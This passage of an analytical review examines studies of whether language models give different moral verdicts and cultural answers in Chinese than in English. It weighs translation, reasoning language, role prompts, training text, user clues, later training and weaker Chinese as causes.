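This counts against the idea that models are simply worse at moral questions in Chinese, but it does not show that the model had adopted Chinese norms. Jin and colleagues do not make clear whether they compared the Chinese answers with those of Chinese participants or of participants worldwide. They say in an appendix that the main analysis did not use their matching of countries to languages, which suggests that they used participants worldwide.

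Inconsistent answers can also bring a model closer to people on this measure. Suppose people save the larger group 80 percent of the time. A model that always saves it is 20 points away from them, while a model that saves it only 75 percent of the time, because its answers are inconsistent, is 5 points away. GPT-4o mini had the worst score, 1.45, largely because its preferences were nearly absolute. So Llama may have looked more human in Chinese because its answers were less consistent in that language.

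Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four groups based on each model's answers. Chinese and English fell into the same group for Llama 3.1 70B but into different groups for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The dilemmas resemble the switch version of the trolley problem more than the footbridge version, so they are not a good test of whether models show anything like the foreign-language effect.

Jin and colleagues also measured how much answers change when the language stays the same. They reworded the dilemmas in five ways and gave them to two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. Pairs of rewordings produced the same choice 81 percent of the time and so differed about 19 percent of the time. In Farid and colleagues' study, English and Chinese verdicts differed on 21 percent of the English-origin items and 18 percent of the Chinese-origin ones. The comparison is rough because the models and items differ,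 but switching languages may change verdicts little more often than rewording the dilemma does. Studies of moral verdicts should report both rates for the same model and items.

### One model against national surveys

National surveys offer a much larger human sample than three people per scenario. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, ten times in each language. Each question asks how justifiable something is, such as divorce, cheating on taxes or the death penalty, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They compared the model's average answers in each language with those of the countries where people speak that language.

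The wording came from the official questionnaires, so translation is less of a concern than in the other studies. The questions are also short and simple, which makes misreading less likely.

The model's answers varied with language, but they did not reproduce the differences between countries. They matched the surveys best for English-speaking and Western European countries. They also generally differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses did. If prompting in a language reliably brought out its speakers' norms, the model's answers should have matched the surveys well for every country.

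The pattern varied by topic:

- **Cheating and bribery.** The model condemned these in nearly every language, more strongly than people do.
- **Sex, divorce, abortion and euthanasia.** Its answers clustered around Western values. Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about what this means outside the West. They call the model more restrictive than the local population in one place, but their discussion implies that it was more permissive, which fits the clustering better.
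- **Political violence.** The answers differed more between countries than people's do. This was a single question, and the model may have understood "political violence" differently in different languages.

These results suggest a third possibility besides local norms and poor accuracy: a model may understand the Chinese question and still give much the same Western-leaning answer as in English. A test would then find little difference between the languages but a poor match with Chinese opinion.

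It is unclear from this study how far this applies to Chinese. The study used one small model from 2024, and the paper gives no separate figures for China. It also uses language as a stand-in for country. The same Mandarin answers represent mainland China, Taiwan, Macao and almost all of Hong Kong, so they cannot match all four populations if those populations disagree. The English answers likewise represent both the United States and most of Kenya's sample.

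### Do the Chinese verdicts favour relationships or context?

If models are more interdependent in Chinese, their Chinese verdicts should give more weight to loyalty, family obligations and harmony. If they are more holistic, they should make more allowance for circumstances, for instance by accepting more excuses and exceptions to rules.

The human data in UniMoral partly fit the first prediction. Chinese speakers reported being more influenced by politeness than speakers of the other languages. Kumar and Jurgens interpret this as a concern for social harmony and respect. But the models do not seem to show the same pattern. Farid and colleagues tested whether the models' choices were related to the participants' scores on moral values such as care, loyalty and authority, and found no significant relationship with any of them in Chinese. Seeking other people's advice was also rare in Qwen's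 explanations, at 6 percent or less in every language.

One result points towards interdependence. On a questionnaire about moral values, the models rated all five values fairly high in Chinese, while in English they rated loyalty and authority lower than care. But the high ratings in Chinese could again reflect a tendency to agree. Farid and colleagues treat the questionnaire cautiously, and they note in the revised paper that these results still come from the earlier set of languages.

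Nobody has properly tested the prediction about holism, although the materials exist. MoralExceptQA covers exceptions to rules, and parts of ETHICS cover whether an excuse is reasonable. The published scores show how often the models agreed with the labels, but not whether they were more lenient in Chinese. They leave out the *net shift*, which is the change in the overall rate of a verdict after flips in opposite directions cancel. If 20 percent of verdicts flipped between English and Chinese, 18 percent could have become more lenient and 2 percent stricter, or 10 percent could have moved each way. Only the first would look like a holistic tendency, and even then researchers would have to rule out a general tendency to answer yes in Chinese.

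## Does the language of the question or of the reasoning move the verdict?

Li and colleagues gave a language model a dilemma in which a man's wealthy parents refuse to support his pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has been with for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. The model condemned the parents when it judged the dilemma in English but took their side in Chinese. It may have read the story differently in Chinese, or it may have reasoned differently about the same story. An ordinary comparison of languages can't separate these explanations because it changes the language of both the story and the reasoning. When Li and colleagues changed them separately, the verdict in this case depended on the language of the reasoning, whichever language the story was in.

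Over nearly 1,900 dilemmas, models were more lenient on average when told to reason in Chinese. Translating the story changed about as many verdicts, but the changes were more evenly split between harsher and more lenient. The leniency is probably real, but the instruction to reason in Chinese also gave the model a role to play, so the language of the reasoning may not have caused it.

### Four versions of each case

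In the experiment, the model received each dilemma in English and in Chinese, with instructions to reason in one language or the other. This gave four conditions, two of them mismatched, such as an English dilemma with Chinese reasoning. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so the task instructions were apparently in English even when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese.

The cases included 847 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide whether the author behaved badly. Readers had blamed the author in 53.6 percent of these posts. The other 1,048 cases came from CMoralEval, the Chinese benchmark. Li and colleagues rewrote these as first-person stories in the style of the forum. The author was originally labeled as in the wrong in half of them. The models had to give a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation.

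DeepSeek R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese cases into English. An automatic measure of similarity in meaning (1 is a perfect match) averaged 0.71 for the Reddit posts and 0.79 for the Chinese cases. AI ratings of the stories' moral content correlated above 0.8 between the two versions, and two bilingual team members checked a random sample.

These checks make serious mistranslation unlikely, but the translators were also told to adapt cultural references where appropriate. YouTube clips became videos on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, and a "frenemy" became a "plastic sister". Translating a story therefore sometimes moved its setting to China, and a model could reasonably judge a family dispute differently in that setting.

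Li and colleagues argue that translation cannot explain their results, partly because the Chinese cases were better translated but showed larger effects. But by their own figures, both the flip rates and the average shifts between languages were slightly smaller for the Chinese cases.

The study included 13 models, all from 2025. Nine completed all four conditions: Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-235B, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano and GPT-OSS-20B. The other four completed only the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, because Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese when instructed to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick do not write out their reasoning before answering.

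### How far each language moved the rate of blame

The 13 models blamed the author less often in the all-Chinese condition than in the all-English one, by an average of 5.8 percentage points on the Reddit cases and 3.7 on the Chinese ones. Nine models became more lenient on the first set and 12 on the second. But Gemini became 9.5 points harsher on the Reddit cases, and Nemotron became 13.7 points harsher on the Chinese ones. Nearly all the models were already more lenient than the human verdicts, so the Chinese condition usually moved them further from those verdicts.

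To find out which language was responsible, let Y(s, r) be the percentage of cases in which a model blames the author when the story is in language s and the instruction is to reason in language r. The two effects for that model are

story effect = ½ × ( |Y(Chinese, English) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(English, Chinese)| )

reasoning effect = ½ × ( |Y(English, Chinese) − Y(English, English)| + |Y(Chinese, Chinese) − Y(Chinese, English)| ).

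Each effect is the average of two comparisons that change only the language of the question or only that of the reasoning. ERNIE is the most extreme example. The table gives the percentage of Reddit cases in which ERNIE blamed the author.

| ERNIE 4.5 | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 54.9 | 33.7 |
| Story in Chinese | 57.4 | 30.9 |

Telling ERNIE to reason in Chinese lowered its rate of blame by 21.2 points for English stories and 26.5 points for Chinese ones, an average of about 24 points. Changing the language of the story moved the rate by less than 3 points on average.

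Li and colleagues report an average reasoning effect of 7.16 points and an average story effect of 3.46 points across the nine models on the Reddit cases. On the Chinese cases, the averages are 6.88 and 3.34. The reasoning effect is about twice as large as the story effect in both sets. But the models differ widely. Both effects were below 3 points for Claude on the Reddit cases, and ERNIE accounts for much of the average reasoning effect.

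The formulas ignore direction, so a model that becomes harsher counts as much as one that becomes more lenient. In a separate regression that accounted for direction, reasoning in Chinese made verdicts more lenient in both sets of cases. Presenting the story in Chinese had no consistent effect, making some models harsher and others more lenient.

The language of the reasoning has the larger effect in both sets of cases, but the ratio of two to one is less certain. Applying the formulas to each model's published rates of blame gives an average reasoning effect of 11.3 points and an average question effect of 7.2 on the Reddit cases, a ratio of about 1.6. On the Chinese cases, the averages are 6.2 and 2.0, a ratio of about 3.

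At least one of the published figures also seems to be wrong. Changing only the reasoning language moves Grok's rate of blame on the Reddit cases by 19 percentage points, but reportedly flips only 12 percent of its verdicts, which is too few to produce that shift. Li and colleagues excluded invalid answers, so the two figures may cover slightly different cases, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap. The safer conclusion is that reasoning language shifted blame more than story language did, though how much more is uncertain.

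### Why similar numbers of flips produce different shifts

The two languages look much more alike when we count flipped verdicts. The flip rates below are averages of the nine models' published rates, and the shifts are the reported averages.

| What changes | Reddit cases: flip rate | Reddit cases: shift in blame | Chinese cases: flip rate | Chinese cases: shift in blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the story language | 18.3% | 3.46 points | 16.1% | 3.34 points |
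| Only the reasoning language | 17.8% | 7.16 points | 13.1% | 6.88 points |

On the Chinese cases, changing the language of the story flipped more verdicts than changing the language of the reasoning in seven of the nine models, but it moved the rate of blame only half as far.

Flips in opposite directions cancel in the net shift. Suppose a model judges 1,000 cases, and each change of language flips 150 verdicts, a flip rate of 15 percent. If changing the reasoning language makes 110 verdicts more lenient and 40 harsher, the net shift is 70 cases toward leniency, or 7 points. If changing the story language makes 92 more lenient and 58 harsher, the net shift is 34 cases, or 3.4 points.

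The data for reasoning language fit this explanation well. For eight of the models, Li and colleagues compared 13,017 pairs of answers to Reddit cases, changing only the reasoning language within each pair. The verdict changed in 2,518 pairs. It was more lenient with Chinese reasoning in 1,710 of them and harsher in 808. The difference of 902 verdicts is 6.9 percent of all pairs, close to the reported average shift of 7.16 points.

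Judging the effect of language requires both the net shift in blame and the share of verdicts that flip. Claude's rate of blame on the Reddit cases hardly changed, which by itself would suggest that language made no difference. But changing the language of only the question or only the reasoning flipped about 13 percent of its verdicts, and changing both flipped nearly 16 percent, so some of the people it blamed were different.

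### How many flips happen by chance?

Some verdicts would change even if the model judged the same story again in the same language. Li and colleagues ran each model only once per case and condition, at temperature 0, and treated the output as deterministic, so they did not measure how often this happens.

But temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) explains that small rounding differences in the hardware can change which piece of text is most probable, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) ran the same tests twenty times at temperature 0 and found that accuracy still varied, even without written reasoning. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models with shorter answers vary less from run to run, because fewer pieces of text are exposed to random variation.

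The confidence intervals in Li's study come from resampling the cases, so they estimate how much the flip rate might change with other stories, but not how much it would change if the models judged the same stories again.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) give a better idea of the baseline in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They gave four models 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum, three times each and all in English. Depending on the model, at least one of the three verdicts differed for 4 to 13 percent of posts, so any two runs would have differed on roughly 3 to 9 percent. The temperature of 0.4 and the choice of five verdicts instead of two probably raised the figure, but their main models did not reason at length, which may have lowered it.

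If chance has a similar effect in Li's experiment, it explains only some of the flips. Rewording also matters, as it did in the trolley dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, about what chance would produce. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3 percent. A translation that changes the tone and moves the story to China is a much bigger revision than a changed detail, so the rewriting, rather than the Chinese language itself, could explain a flip rate of 16 to 18 percent.

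The flip rates when both languages change also suggest that chance matters. A yes-or-no verdict that flips twice returns to where it started. If changing the story language and changing the reasoning language flipped verdicts independently, changing both should flip about

18.3% + 17.8% − 2 × (18.3% × 17.8%) ≈ 30%

of the Reddit verdicts. The actual average was 21 percent. For the Chinese cases, the same calculation gives 25 percent, compared with an actual 18 percent.

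Li and colleagues infer that many dilemmas are "doubly vulnerable", meaning that either change alone is enough to flip the verdict. They estimate that about half of the unstable Reddit cases are doubly vulnerable, but acknowledge that they did not track individual cases to count them.

Chance would produce the same overlap. If a dilemma is so close that the model blames the author half the time in any language, the verdict will differ between any two conditions half the time, whether one language changes or both. If all the flips came from such cases, the three flip rates would be equal. Nemotron's rates on the Reddit cases are nearly equal, at 22.9 percent when the story language changes, 23.0 percent when the reasoning language changes and 22.6 percent when both change. Real language effects that change the verdict only in close cases would look similar, so the experiment needs repeated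 runs to distinguish them from chance.

Chance cannot explain the overall leniency, however. Random flips would go in each direction about equally often, but of the more than 2,500 flips between reasoning languages, 68 percent were more lenient in Chinese. The net shift is therefore better evidence of a systematic effect than the flip rate is.

### Reasoning in Chinese, or playing a Chinese speaker?

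The experiment set the reasoning language with an instruction that began, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." The English version described a native English speaker. These instructions set a role as well as a language, much like the country labels that shifted answers to cultural questionnaires. The role could explain the shift, since a model might judge more leniently when imitating what it takes to be a Chinese person's opinion.

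The instruction to reason in a particular language can affect the verdict even when the reasoning language doesn't change. When ERNIE read the Chinese cases in Chinese, it never obeyed the instruction to reason in English. Yet it blamed the author in 43.6 percent of cases when given that instruction, compared with 31.5 percent when told to reason in Chinese. The 12-point difference must therefore come from something else in the instruction, such as the role or the required language of the final answer.

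Results from the other models raise a similar doubt. If the language of the reasoning were the main cause of the reasoning effect, models that often failed to switch languages should generally show a smaller effect. Six models reasoned in English on Chinese stories more than 90 percent of the time when told to, and their reasoning effect averaged 5.2 points. DeepSeek, Grok and ERNIE switched less often, but their effect averaged 10.7 points. Failure to switch does not explain all of the reasoning effect, though, because even in the six models that usually switched, it was larger than the story effect (5.2 points versus 3.5).

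Li and colleagues tested the effect of the role on 30 stories and three models by replacing it with an instruction to answer in Chinese while applying the same moral standards as in English. Flips relative to the English condition fell from 50.0 to 36.7 percent for ERNIE, from 28.6 to 25.0 percent for Qwen and from 11.5 to 7.7 percent for Claude. They conclude that Qwen's effect is genuine and the other two are mixed.

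The experiment used too few stories to support those distinctions. In raw counts, flips fell from 15 to 11 for ERNIE and by just one each for Qwen and Claude. Some of the remaining flips could also be due to chance, since the experiment again did not repeat the English condition.

An earlier pilot gives some evidence that the leniency does not depend on the role. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) gave five models the same 847 Reddit posts, but described each model only as "an impartial evaluator". On posts where people had assigned blame, DeepSeek's and Qwen's rates of blame fell by more than 20 percent in Chinese, while Claude's verdicts were stable. But the pilot did not control the reasoning language, so the translated stories could have caused the drop.

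A cleaner experiment would set the language without mentioning a speaker. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by starting the model's reasoning with a few neutral words, "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, which the model then tends to keep using. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), this is more reliable than an instruction, which models sometimes ignore. *Language Matters* (2025) used such a method to vary the reasoning language on questions about culture while keeping the questions in English. Nobody seems to have tried it on Li's moral dilemmas, although it would avoid both giving the model a role and relying on an instruction it might not follow.

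Even with this method, differences in reasoning quality could explain a change in verdict. A model that reasons less well in Chinese may miss a detail that makes the author look bad. *MET* (2026) used starting words to make a small Qwen model reason in users' native languages on a moral reasoning test, and the model's average score fell by 2.17.

Shorter reasoning is another possible cause. Li and colleagues report that the written reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese as in English, and suggest that less deliberation might lead to more lenient verdicts. But they counted characters, and a Chinese character carries far more meaning than an English letter. A thousand English words take up about 6,000 characters with spaces, while a Chinese translation typically needs fewer than 2,000. Most of the fourfold difference could therefore come from the writing system. Translating the Chinese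 reasoning into English and then counting words would show whether the models had considered less.

### More lenient, or guided by different values?

A model can become more lenient in two ways. In a *severity shift*, it judges everything more harshly or more leniently but still ranks moral considerations in the same order. In a *priority shift*, it gives some considerations more weight and others less. For example, a teacher who adds five points to every essay makes a severity shift, and a teacher who starts to reward originality over spelling makes a priority shift.

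To distinguish them, Li and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They split authority into family authority and social authority, making seven concerns in all. Five AI models scored each story from −2 to 2 on how strongly each concern guided the author. A regression then estimated how the scores affected the probability P that a model blamed the author:

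log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + Σ b_d × (score for concern d).

The term b₀ is the model's general severity, its tendency to blame when all the scores are zero. Each weight b_d measures how much an author's concern with d raises or lowers the blame. For most models the weight on care was close to −1, so they were much more forgiving of authors who acted out of care.

Severity (b₀) changed the most. On the Reddit cases, it moved by 0.36 on average when the reasoning language changed and by 0.18 when the story language changed. A fall of 0.36 lowers the chance of blame in an evenly balanced case from 50 to 41 percent. Most of the other weights moved by 0.05 to 0.12.

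The order of the weights also stayed similar, with a mean rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the same order. With seven concerns, that is about the same as swapping three separate pairs of neighbours, which gives 0.89. Farid and colleagues also found that verdicts changed more between languages than the moral reasoning behind them.

A rank correlation can miss a small change that all the models share. On the Reddit cases, all nine models' weights on purity were more negative in the all-Chinese condition than in the all-English one, by 0.05 to 0.26, meaning the models were more forgiving towards authors who cared about purity or decency. This looks like a modest priority shift on top of the severity shift. It came mainly from the language of the story, so the translations may be responsible. Purity was also the concern on which the AI scorers agreed least.

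Li and colleagues describe their results in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They call the change "calibration drift, not value drift", meaning that models change how harshly they judge but not what they prioritise. Later they write that the reasoning language "activates different moral frameworks". In one of their examples, an online forum's administrator deletes all controversial threads. A model condemned this as censorship in English, but in Chinese it defended the administrator for keeping order and mentioned how China manages social media. In another, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a secret daughter. The English answer blamed her for violating his privacy, while the Chinese one excused her because she acted out of responsibility to the family.

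The examples are weaker evidence than the regression. Li and colleagues picked them because the verdict flipped and the moral scores changed a lot, so they cannot show what usually happens. They also compare only the all-English and all-Chinese conditions, so they cannot show that the reasoning language was responsible. And a model that has reached the opposite verdict will give a different justification. The regression covers all the cases and mostly supports a severity shift, though individual verdicts may still depend on different values.

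### Comparison with bilingual people

The foreign-language effect found in bilingual people does not explain these results well. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 97 results from 9,672 people. They found an effect of 0.32 standard deviations for dilemmas like the footbridge, but no reliable effect (0.12) for everyday moral stories, the kind closest to Li's cases. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, favour the explanation that norms have less influence on people in a foreign language. A similar effect could make a model more lenient in Chinese if Chinese were its weaker language. But on the Reddit cases, the four models whose rates of blame fell most in the all-Chinese condition were ERNIE, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, all from Chinese companies.

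## What could make a model answer differently in Chinese?

Poor Chinese is unlikely to be the whole reason why Chinese companies' models judged more leniently in Chinese. There are at least four possible causes of a language effect, and more than one could be at work:

- **Training text.** Chinese and English texts say different things, and a model draws more on what it read in the language of the prompt.
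- **A clue about the user.** The model treats a Chinese prompt as a sign that the user is in China and adjusts its answer.
- **Later training.** After a model has learned from text, developers train it on people's preferences between answers. That stage may have worked mainly in English, or it may have given the model one manner in every language.
- **Weaker Chinese.** The model understands or reasons less well in Chinese.

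### What the training text says

If Chinese writers explain behaviour by circumstances more often than English writers do, a model trained to continue Chinese text should do the same. The clearest evidence that training text can influence a model's answers in this way comes from politics.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed text from the Chinese state through the web and into models' answers. They collected about 730,000 articles. Some were newspaper articles published from government scripts, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched for matching text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with the articles, 41 times the number of pages from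 Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned Chinese leaders and political institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese, and further trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text: the scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and ordinary web pages. All three copies became more favourable to the Chinese government when prompted in Chinese, but the scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave a more favourable answer than the original model in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it. Since the other state-controlled news covered similar events in the same language, the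 extra effect of the scripted news must come from how it presents those events.

Commercial models show the pattern this would produce. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the answer that reflected better on the country, leader or institution in question. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for 70 questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for 191 questions about other subjects.

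The 75.3 percent measures how often one answer seemed more favourable, not by how much, so a slight but consistent difference in tone could produce it. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, but the difference persisted in stronger ones. With an AI judge, the answer to the Chinese prompt won 72.6 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o.

Waight and colleagues could not retrain a commercial model without state media, so their evidence that state media affects such models is indirect. They compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English.

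All this concerns the content of answers rather than reasoning style. A model could defend the Chinese government with strict categories and formal logic, or criticise it by appealing to context. The study makes it more plausible that Chinese text could also teach a model to group objects by relationship, but only if Chinese and English texts consistently differ in how they group objects. The attempt to trace OLMo's moral answers to its training text found no link between the two.

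Researchers could test this with a similar experiment, training one copy of a model on Chinese novels and another on Chinese translations of English novels, then giving both the word-grouping and attribution tasks in Chinese. Since both copies would be trained on Chinese text, if only the first became more holistic, the cause would be something in what Chinese authors write.

Newer models still show the political difference. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked models from several countries hundreds of politically sensitive questions. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. They were also slightly more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, than in Traditional Chinese, used mainly in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Grammar is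 unlikely to explain the difference between the two scripts. It could come from differences in the training texts, or from models treating the script as a sign of where the user lives.

The gap between languages was much larger in the Chinese models. Their developers may have used more text from mainland China, but Chinese companies must also follow rules about political content, and may have trained their models to follow those rules more closely in Chinese. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training text alone.

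### A clue about who is asking

If a model answers differently in Chinese because the language is a clue to who is asking, then stating the user's country should make the language matter much less.

The most direct test is Jeripity Venkata's study of personal advice, which collected 840 answers. The table gives the average scores for the Chinese and English prompts. A higher score means more individualist advice, and each average covers 30 answers, ten from each model.

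| | No country stated | "I am from China" |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 4.23 | 3.50 |
| Chinese prompt | 3.95 | 3.50 |

When the prompt didn't state a country, the advice was 0.28 points more collectivist in Chinese than in English. The difference vanished when the prompt did state one. If the effects of language and country simply added together, a Chinese prompt that mentioned China should have scored about 4.23 − 0.28 − 0.73 = 3.22, but it scored 3.50. The Chinese prompt and the sentence about China seem to have supplied some of the same information, and the sentence supplied more of it.

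The user's country may have affected the top-left figure, because the AI graders received it along with each answer, and for that condition it was the United States. The effect was probably small, because the same English prompts scored 4.17 when the country given was Nigeria. A bigger problem is that 30 answers are too few to measure an interaction of this size with any confidence.

The opposite shifts in Claude and Gemini across all the countries are also uncertain. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini, but a simple correction for testing three models lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.017. With that correction, Claude's result is borderline and Gemini's is not significant. Averaged over the three models, using the local language changed the advice by only 0.03 points.

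The two AI graders' scores correlated at only 0.575. The graders apparently read each answer in its original language, so they could have judged Chinese or Hindi text differently from English text with the same meaning. Such a bias would tend to move all three models' scores in the same direction, so it does not easily explain why Claude's and Gemini's scores moved in opposite directions. Jeripity Venkata worked alone, and no one else seems to have repeated the experiment.

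Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek’s WEIRD Behavior*, crossed language with country in a survey. They gave four GPT models and two DeepSeek models 24 questions about work, family and society, and turned the answers into scores on six cultural dimensions. They then summed the distances between these scores and those of people in China and the United States.

| Prompt | Distance from China, no country stated | Distance from China, with a Chinese label | Distance from the US, no country stated | Distance from the US, with an American label |
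|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,350 | 948 | 655 | 682 |
| Chinese | 1,145 | 1,059 | 868 | 855 |

Switching from English to Chinese brought the models 15.2 percent closer to China. Adding a Chinese country label to the English prompt brought them 29.8 percent closer. Using both brought them only about 21.5 percent closer, so switching to Chinese didn't help once the model had the label. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found much the same with ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). Stating a cultural perspective improved the match with people's answers more than changing the language did, and combining the two was no better than stating the perspective in English.

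The wording of Luther and Brown's survey probably encouraged this. To keep the models from refusing, they asked what "the average person" feels instead of what the model feels. Without a label to show where that person lives, the language of the question is the best clue available.

But the last column of the table counts against this explanation. Answers in Chinese were 213 points further from the United States than answers in English. If the language were only a clue, telling the model to answer as an American should have closed most of that gap. It closed about 13 points, or 6 percent, so something about the Chinese prompt was still affecting the answers.

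The models may have followed the label less well in Chinese. The Chinese label had a much smaller effect in Chinese than in English, although there was less room for it to help. The survey's translation could also matter. The models also differed widely, which the totals don't show. GPT-4.1 matched China closely when prompted in Chinese, while GPT-5 and both DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China under every combination of prompt language and label.

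Ozerov tried a less direct clue, telling models that a company in a particular country was using them internally. Some were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States, even though nobody had asked them to answer as a Chinese person. Ozerov also cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that models form internal estimates of user traits such as education, and that changing those estimates changes the answers.

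A model may still make poor use of a clue to the user's culture. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an "explicit–implicit localization gap", the difference between how well models adapt to a user's culture when the prompt states it and when it only implies it. A model that can give advice suited to a family in Chengdu when the prompt says where they live may not give that advice just because the question is in Chinese.

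### Training on people's preferences

After its initial training on text, a model can continue a question in many ways, including with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and often have people compare pairs of answers so they can train it to produce the kind people prefer. This later stage could widen or narrow the difference between languages.

English-centred training could either reduce or increase the difference between a model's Chinese and English answers. If most of the people comparing answers during training are English speakers who like advice about personal choice, the model may learn to give such advice in every language, which would reduce the difference. But if the training mainly affects the English answers, the Chinese answers may stay closer to ordinary Chinese text, which would increase it. Predicting the effect therefore requires knowing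 how well the training carries over to Chinese.

Some findings fit the idea that a model answers in the same manner everywhere. Jeripity Venkata found that models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the users' countries. His published averages imply a gap of about 1.2 points for China. He suggests that English-speaking raters and English training text are each partly responsible, but his experiment cannot separate their effects. His benchmark for China is also rough, because for two of the ten dilemmas it treats low religiosity as individualism, which gives China almost the highest possible individualist score on them.

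Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models from different countries gave very similar answers, which were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance. Later training may have smoothed out the differences, since developers everywhere train chatbots to be polite and balanced. But the similarity could also arise because developers use much of the same web text, or because a neutral answer is the safest choice on a survey scale.

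There is better evidence that later training in English does not remove every difference. Waight and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on Chinese news, then gave every copy the same English examples of how to follow instructions. The copies trained on scripted news remained more favourable to China, especially in Chinese. But those examples taught the model to answer questions and did not include people's preferences about politics or advice. A commercial developer's later training is also much more extensive.

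The language used for fine-tuning may change a model's answers. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 in different languages changed its responses to cultural questions. Either the language or the content of the examples could have caused this.

Researchers could test this explanation by giving the tasks in Chinese and English to published intermediate versions of a model, from before and after each stage of later training. This would show whether the training creates the gap between languages or narrows it by imposing a common style of answering. No study discussed here has done this, so the explanation has the least direct evidence of the four.

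### Poorer performance in Chinese

A model with weaker Chinese may miss part of a question, ignore an instruction or answer less consistently. This could make it look more holistic on some tests, such as the syllogisms and the forecasts of change, even if it isn't reasoning more holistically.

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separate general skill in a language from access to local knowledge. They gave about 80 models two kinds of multiple-choice questions, in English and in one of 13 other languages. Some questions needed no cultural knowledge, while others concerned a particular country. To compare the two sets fairly, they estimated the difficulty *b* of each question and the ability θ of each model on each set in each language, with

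P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The models' ability was on average 0.44 lower in Chinese than in English on general questions, but 0.48 higher on questions about China. A model with a 75 percent chance of answering a question correctly in English would therefore have about a 66 percent chance in Chinese if the question were general, and about an 83 percent chance if it were about China.

Zhang and colleagues treat the difference on general questions as the cost of weaker Chinese, and subtract it:

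0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92.

By this estimate, Chinese gives models a large advantage in retrieving knowledge about China, but their weaker Chinese offsets about half of it. The advantage was larger in models from Chinese developers.

Translation could account for some of the 0.92. The general questions came from an English test that others had translated into Chinese, while Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to translate the questions about China from Chinese into English. If translation makes questions slightly harder, scores would be lower in Chinese on the general questions and lower in English on the questions about China, which is the observed pattern. Native speakers checked the English translations and removed poor ones, so the effect may be small, but the method assumes there is none.

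The subtraction would be useful in studies of cognitive style, although knowing more about Chinese history in Chinese is not the same as reasoning holistically in Chinese. Suppose a model's rejection rate for valid arguments with absurd conclusions is 30 percentage points higher in Chinese than in English. If its rejection rate for valid abstract arguments is also 25 points higher in Chinese, subtracting that gap leaves only about 5 points that could be due to a holistic style.

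A general weakness in Chinese doesn't easily explain several of the results. Such a weakness should fade as models improve, but the political difference was larger in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5, and larger in Claude Opus than in the smaller Claude Sonnet. On word grouping, random errors should pull scores towards zero, but GPT-4o's score was further from zero in Chinese than in English. ERNIE's score was closer to zero in Chinese, which fits random errors better, though it would be odd for a Chinese company's model to be the one that struggles with Chinese.

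Weakness in a language is a better explanation for small or older models. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that a model could express different cultural values in Chinese and English, but that answers differed more between sizes of the same model than between model families. Capability may therefore have mattered as much as culture.

### Do Chinese and English share the same concepts inside a model?

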